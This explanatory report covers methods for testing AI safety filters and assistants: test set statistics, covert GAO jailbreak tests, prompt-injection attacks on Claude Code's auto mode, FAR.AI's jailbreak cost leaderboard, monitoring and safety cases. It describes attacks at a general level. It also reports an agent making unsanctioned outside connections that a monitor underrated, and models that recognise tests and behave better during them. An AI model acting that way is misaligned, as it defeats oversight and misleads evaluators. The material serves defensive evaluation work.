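Suppose the filter blocks 500 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers read all 500 that scored just below the blocking threshold and find 15 harmful ones. They also read a random tenth of the other 9,000 and find one more. The estimate is 15 + 1/0.1, or 25 missed messages. It is rough because ten of the 25 are extrapolated from a single message, but reading only the messages just below the threshold would have given an estimate of 15.

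Logs also have gaps. Bowman and Dahl point out that people's questions to a product reflect what they think it can do. Evaders who have given up on the assistant won't be in its logs, and those who remain will have adapted to the old filter. Logged messages may also contain medical or financial details. The company can keep the review in-house and delete the sample after a fixed period. Its staff can write new messages modelled on the real ones to share with the vendor, although these will be less realistic.

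Stratifying, or sampling each group separately, ensures that smaller groups have enough messages. Test sets translated into several languages also need to be adapted to each one. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It omits HateCheck's tests of reclaimed slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, and adapts the misspellings to Arabic and Chinese script. For AfriGuard, native speakers corrected the translated prompts.

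Each harmful message should also have a harmless counterpart, as in HateCheck and JailbreakBench. The company can then count a success only when the filter classifies both messages correctly, as in a contrast set.

### Held-out attacks and private items

If the vendor trains the filter on misspellings and the company tests it on other misspellings, the result shows little about role-play attacks. A stricter test leaves a whole family of attacks out of the vendor's training data, much as Fomin held out whole datasets. Even then, the number of held-out families limits the conclusion. Two thousand messages from two families give a precise result for those two, but a third could still get past the filter much more often.

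Keeping test items private stops the vendor from training on them, which matters with large models because their training data may include any public test. But sending a private test to a vendor's servers gives the vendor a copy, so the company should either run the filter on its own machines or sign a contract that bars the vendor from keeping the messages.

Scores also leak information. Suppose a vendor submits 50 equally good versions of a filter to a 1,000-item test and reports the best result. If the true accuracy is 85% and the versions' errors are independent, luck alone will add about 2.5 points to the reported score. The company should therefore limit how many versions a vendor can submit.

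Keeping a test set private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Land and Bikel could look for wrong labels because they had access to the items. An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can do the same for a private test.

Replacing old items makes scores from different years harder to compare. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers in machine translation have long accepted this with their yearly test sets. The company can run the old and new tests on the same filter to estimate how much the difficulty has changed, though the change may differ for another filter.

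### A test set for the company's filter

Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, 60% in group A's language and 40% in group B's, and about 1% of them are harmful. A test set for its filter could look like this.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Messages to the assistant over the next three months, including those from evaders who see only whether a message got through |
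| Strata | Group A's and group B's language, with message lengths matched to the logs |
| Attack types known to the vendor | Misspelled or broken-up words, rewording, role-play, padding with harmless text |
| Held-out attack types | Code words, mixing two languages |
| Labels | Three reviewers who know the language apply the company's written rules, and the company keeps all three votes |

The ordinary messages come from a random sample of the logs. For the attacks, staff write 400 distinct harmful requests in each language, modelled on logged cases, and pair each with a harmless counterpart. They alter both messages in each pair in the same three of the six ways, which gives 200 harmful requests per attack type in each language. An altered harmful message counts only if at least two reviewers agree that it still asks for something forbidden and that the assistant could understand it.

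| Part of the test | Messages per language | What it measures | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random logged messages | 3,000 | Harmless messages wrongly blocked | ±0.7 points at a rate of 4% |
| Altered harmful requests | 1,200 | Share blocked | ±2.7 points at 80% |
| One attack type alone | 200 of the 1,200 | Share blocked | ±5.5 points at 80% |
| Altered harmless counterparts | 1,200 | Harmless messages wrongly blocked | ±2.7 points at a rate of 20% |

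The margins of error for the altered messages account for clustering, since each request appears three times. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so the 1,200 messages give about as much precision as 857 independent ones. The logged sample can't replace the written requests, because its 3,000 messages include only about 30 harmful ones. If the filter blocked 62% of those, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

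The whole test has 10,800 messages. At Bowman and Dahl's minimum of 45 seconds per judgement, three reviewers per message would need 405 hours in total, or about $6,100 at $15 an hour. Altering the requests and their counterparts would take another 80 to 240 hours at the speed of Gardner's experts. Staff who know both the language and the company's rules will probably cost more than $15 an hour.

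A test of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between two filters in one language, but not a difference of 1 point. It sends each message only once, so it doesn't test the filters against an evader who changes a message after seeing it blocked.

The company weights the two languages by their share of harmful messages to estimate the share of attacks blocked across its users. It should also report the result for each of the twelve combinations of language and attack type. Suppose the filter blocks 75% of the altered requests in group B's language but only 50% of those that mix two languages. The lowest of several results is often low partly by chance, so the company should write 200 new mixed-language requests and test the filter on them. If the filter again blocks only about half, the vendor has a specific fault to fix.

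## What does testing a live system show that a dataset cannot?

The company uses its new test set to test only the filter, and sends each message once. Its users deal with a larger system. The assistant may refuse a message that gets past the filter, and someone who keeps sending blocked messages may lose their account. But users can also try again, and the assistant may be able to read web pages or send emails.

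### What deployment adds

Each part of a deployed system can make attacks harder or easier than a test of the bare model suggests.

| Part | How it can make attacks harder | How it can make attacks easier |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | They stop some replies that the model would have given | Each block tells an attacker which wording to avoid |
| Monitoring and account controls | The provider can suspend someone who keeps trying | Some types of account may get more lenient treatment |
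| Tools | The provider can limit what the assistant may do | Web pages and documents can carry hidden instructions, and a successful attack can do more damage |
| Conversation history | A filter that reads the whole conversation may notice a pattern | An attacker can build up to a request over many messages |
| Updates | They repair known weaknesses | They can introduce new ones |

A model's score can therefore overstate or understate the system's robustness, and good scores for each part don't show that the whole system is robust. Suppose that 15% of altered harmful messages get past the company's filter, and that the assistant answers 10% of the same messages when there is no filter. The share of messages that get a harmful answer is 1.5% if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, but 10% if every disguise that fools the assistant also fools the filter. The company has to send the messages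 through the whole system to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

### Static scores and attackers who adapt

Outsiders find it hard to tell how easily chat models break. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observes that social media posts make breaking them look easy, while some companies' papers make it look hard. Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether the attacker could adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break defences, most of which had looked almost perfect in their original tests.

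The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found a similar contrast in live products. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators posed as ordinary customers with little knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

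According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer, and got every chatbot to give information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. Each test took less than 12 hours. GAO had planned to give up after 24 working hours without a result.

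If the investigators had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they would have reported an attack success rate of 0%. Comparing the prewritten prompts with the improvised ones isn't a controlled experiment, because improvising also gave the investigators more time and more attempts. But a real attacker whose first prompts fail can also improvise and keep trying.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and told GAO that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. Yet the one conversation that mattered to an attacker had succeeded. A dataset that scores each reply separately would record mostly safe behaviour and could miss harm that builds up across replies that each look acceptable.

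The test also showed how the controls around a model work in practice. All four chatbots' safeguards were triggered at some point, for example by refusing or removing content. One company suspended the covert account, but only after the test ended. The investigators had paid for upgraded access to Grok. Its maker, SpaceXAI, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for paying account holders in the United States, so a free account might have had different safeguards.

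GAO checked the information with outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, and by visiting suggested locations. It did not carry out any plan, so it couldn't verify every step. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which chatbot gave which result, and that all four companies say they have since improved their safeguards. Four successes in four tests prove that such attacks were possible, but the true success rate for testers like these could be as low as 47%.

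Static tests can still reveal large differences between models, which helps someone choosing between them. In a 2025 test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts and American models to 8%, according to GovConExec. But the 8% would have been a poor guide to what GAO's investigators could get from four American chatbots the following spring.

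### One product, five failure rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. It normally asks the user for permission before risky actions, but in auto mode a classifier decides instead. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team accounts would use auto mode by default, and reported the results of several tests.

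Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked against one of those models, Claude Opus 5, in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes Rehberger as one of the most credible researchers on prompt injection. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, while two configurations of another version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate.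 Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%.

Both results can be correct, because they measure different things. The 0% is an average over a fixed set of attacks that Trajectory Labs had tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The 60–80% is the success rate of one method that somebody had already found to work on the current system. If Trajectory Labs had included that method as a seventy-third scenario, the average would have risen only to about 1%, even though an attacker who knew the method would have succeeded more than half the time.

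The 0% also shows little about how much auto mode helps, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. With auto mode and the other permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against these models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks were not harmless in general, since they succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with its own automatic reviewer.

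Other tests of auto mode produced further figures.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios | An attack that would do irreversible harm | 0% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after repairs | An attack the classifier misses | 7% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into a coding study | A command the classifier allows | 11% |
| Real use, as Anthropic reported it earlier in 2026 | A dangerous action the classifier misses | 17% |
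| Rehberger's attack | A run in which the attack works | 60–80% |

In one study, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission request for a dangerous command. The testers approved 86% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier allowed 11%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study supports the claim that auto mode is better than hurried human review, but it doesn't show whether auto mode can resist a skilled attacker.

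The 17% appears in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), which independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user left the scope or risk unclear. It found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier did not check file edits.

The 7% comes from expert red teaming, in which skilled testers look for ways to defeat a system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had withheld. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Because Anthropic never saw these attacks, the result is evidence that the improvement worked on more than the reported examples.

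Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" rather than treating it as a vulnerability. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and thinks users should get their real protection from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Rehberger thought this was inconsistent with advertising a 0% success rate. Anthropic does say in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. But a reader who remembered only the 0% would probably expect more protection than Anthropic promises.

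Rehberger's runs also showed a problem in how two parts of the system interact. In a few runs, the model detected that something was wrong and issued a command to stop the damage, but auto mode blocked it. If the two parts had been tested separately, the model's detection would have counted as a success, and the classifier's blocking of a drastic command might have too.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

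A success rate doesn't measure how much work an attack took. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated this for four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

Running every candidate jailbreak on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so the team tested in three stages. In each of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, they first tried each candidate on eight requests. Candidates that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 new ones, and those that passed this second stage were tried on all 72 in that area. The team called a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of an area's requests.

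| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Unlike the attacker-effort curves described earlier, this work estimates the price of finding a method that an attacker can reuse. The ranking is more reliable than the prices. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more, and they don't account for the attacker's skill. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. If each candidate cost the same to test, an equally skilled attacker would pay roughly a twelfth of the listed price, not counting their own time. All the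 expert candidates came from one person, so another expert might have done better or worse.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that depends partly on how much testing the team did. If the team had tested more candidates without finding a universal jailbreak, the bound would have been higher for the same models.

Random testing found mostly the same weak spots as expert testing. Across the ten pairs of area and vulnerable model, the success rates of the random and expert candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A company without an expert could use random candidates to decide where to look first, though an expert would probably find much more there.

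Some attacks may have worked even where the table shows zero, because it counts only universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that succeeded on half the requests would not count, although it would be enough for an attacker with one question. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of successful attacks in a sample that people checked. At that average rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold. The judge probably missed fewer successes among the strongest attacks, since hundreds of candidates passed, but the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

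GAO got information for attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT in the spring, while Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and GPT models in July. Newer safeguards may explain some of this difference, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the previous versions either. The tests also had different aims. GAO's investigators needed to succeed only once, in one conversation, and could adapt to each answer. Timm and colleagues looked for methods that worked on most requests, and they fixed their attacks in advance, including any follow-up messages. They also used the providers' developer interfaces, so their test may have missed controls in the consumer products.

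Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version because running them at this scale would cost too much. The leaderboard therefore tests live services, but mostly with fixed attacks.

A result can also go out of date within weeks. The team tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The number of expert-made universal jailbreaks for biological requests fell from ten to zero, but in each of the other areas it stayed about the same or rose. A company that read only the biological result would have misjudged the update.

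### Bounties, staged release and monitoring

Companies can also learn from real users and from outsiders who look for flaws. The table compares these methods with the three kinds of test described so far.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Whether skilled people can succeed in a given time | How often less skilled people would succeed |
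| Cost to break | How difficult several systems are to break with the same tools | The price for someone with other tools or skills |
| Covert testing | What a customer with an ordinary account can obtain | A precise success rate, if there are only a few tests |
| Bug bounty | Which flaws outsiders find and report | How many people tried and failed |
| Staged release | The failure rate among the first users, if reviewers can find the failures | How attackers will behave once many people use the system |
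| Monitoring | Trends in the attacks it detects | How many attacks it misses |

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It attracts people with skills the company may not have, but its results are hard to turn into a rate. Three valid reports in a year could come from three people who each spent an afternoon on the system or from 3,000 who spent months on it. The number of valid reports also depends on which flaws the rules cover. Anthropic judged Rehberger's attack to be outside what auto mode promises to stop, so a count of accepted vulnerabilities would not include it. Someone who can earn more by using a flaw than by reporting it may not report it.

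In a staged release, a company gives a new system to a small group first. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team accounts but initially left it optional for enterprise customers, which gave their administrators time to review the change. The company with the filter could try a new version on 5% of its traffic for two weeks. If the company receives 10,000 messages a day, the new version would handle 7,000 in that time, about 70 of them harmful. That is enough to find frequent failures but not to measure how often a rare one happens. Attackers also may not have noticed the new version yet.

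Monitoring covers far more messages than any test, but the company has to know what the monitor selects. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode helped, but the percentages are of flagged sessions, not all sessions.

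If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the published percentages would mean 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. These counts are invented, but without the real ones, the percentages can't show which mode causes more harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so those who used auto mode may have had different tasks.

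Some failures in a live system never reach a reviewer. In September 2026, an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent about twelve minutes after it connected to an outside chatbot. A later review found other outside connections that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. It had sometimes classed an attempt as failed because the agent got nothing useful from it. This case involved the agent's own behaviour rather than a user's attack, but a monitor for attacks can make the same mistake.

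A company can use two detection methods to estimate how many successful attacks it misses. Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 successful attacks, and reviewers working separately find 15, 10 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught two-thirds of the reviewers' cases. If it caught two-thirds of all cases, there were about 60, and neither method found 15 of them. This estimate works only if the two methods fail independently. If both tend to miss the same kinds of attack, it will be too low.

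A second option is to plant known attacks in live traffic, much as Apollo inserted attacks into session records, and count how many the monitor catches. The company knows how many attacks it planted, so it can calculate the share caught, but real attackers may use methods that it didn't think to plant.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Benchmarks and live tests can support different parts of it. A benchmark can cover many languages and known attack types with little effort, and the company can repeat it after every update. Live tests cover fewer cases but can test the whole system against people who adapt their attacks.

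Benchmarks are also too small to show whether the rarest failures have become less common. Kaur calculates that if a system's original failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can't make it twice as likely that the rate has halved as that it has stayed the same. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other evidence for such failures instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

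If the pieces of evidence are independent, they combine by multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{results})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\Lambda_1\times\Lambda_2$$

Each $\Lambda$ is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of that result if the system is safe. Suppose the company thinks its system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A clean benchmark result is half as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, and a failed red-team campaign is one-ninth as likely. Together, these results lower the odds that the system is unsafe from 1:1 to 1:18, which is a probability of about 5%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark for failures with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as that campaign.

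The multiplication is misleading when the tests share a weakness. For example, some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a safe system passes each campaign 90% of the time, while an unsafe system has a 20% chance of recognising and passing every campaign and otherwise passes each one 10% of the time.

| Campaigns passed | How strongly this favours "safe" if no system recognises tests | If 20% of unsafe systems do |
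|---|---|---|
| One | 9 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Three | 729 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

If a model can recognise tests, three test campaigns are hardly more convincing than one. Kaur makes the general point that combining more tests can't solve this problem if the model adopts one strategy for all the tests it recognises. Covert accounts help when a provider treats known testers differently, but the model may still recognise a test from its unusual wording. Monitoring real traffic avoids the problem because the failures it finds didn't occur in tests, which is one reason to include monitoring in a safety case.

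The company could argue that someone who sees only whether a message got through, and gives up after twenty tries, will rarely get a harmful answer in the next three months.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks most known kinds of attack in both languages | The company's test set, run again after each update | The vendor has trained on the messages |
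| Few people get past the whole system in twenty tries | Testers with ordinary accounts who don't know how the filter works | The testers are less skilled than real attackers |
| The company will notice most successful attacks | Planted attacks and two separate methods of review | Real attacks look different from the planted ones |
| The evidence still applies to the current system | A record of every change to the filter, assistant and tools | The provider changes the assistant without telling the company |

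The second part of the argument needs many testers, because each person counts as only one trial. If 20 testers all fail, the true success rate for similar people could still be almost 14%. The company would also have to decide what happens if one of them succeeds. Repairing the fault that tester found would change the system slightly, so the other 19 results would no longer fully apply to it.

NIST also says in its 2025 and 2026 guidance, described earlier, that benchmarks are not enough. In a publication separate from its covert tests, GAO argues that developers will need to monitor and address vulnerabilities continuously, but it leaves open how benchmarks or auditing tools could help.

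Government tests may eventually give buyers some of this evidence, but only if buyers can read the results. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before deployment. Within a week, the department had removed details of the agreement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

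FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard, based on its leaderboard, requiring models to resist common jailbreaks that other developers' products already withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require models to meet this standard when they buy AI systems. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks known defences, but that passing doesn't make a model secure. The company could use the standard to rule out weak models for its assistant, then have its own testers focus on the rest.
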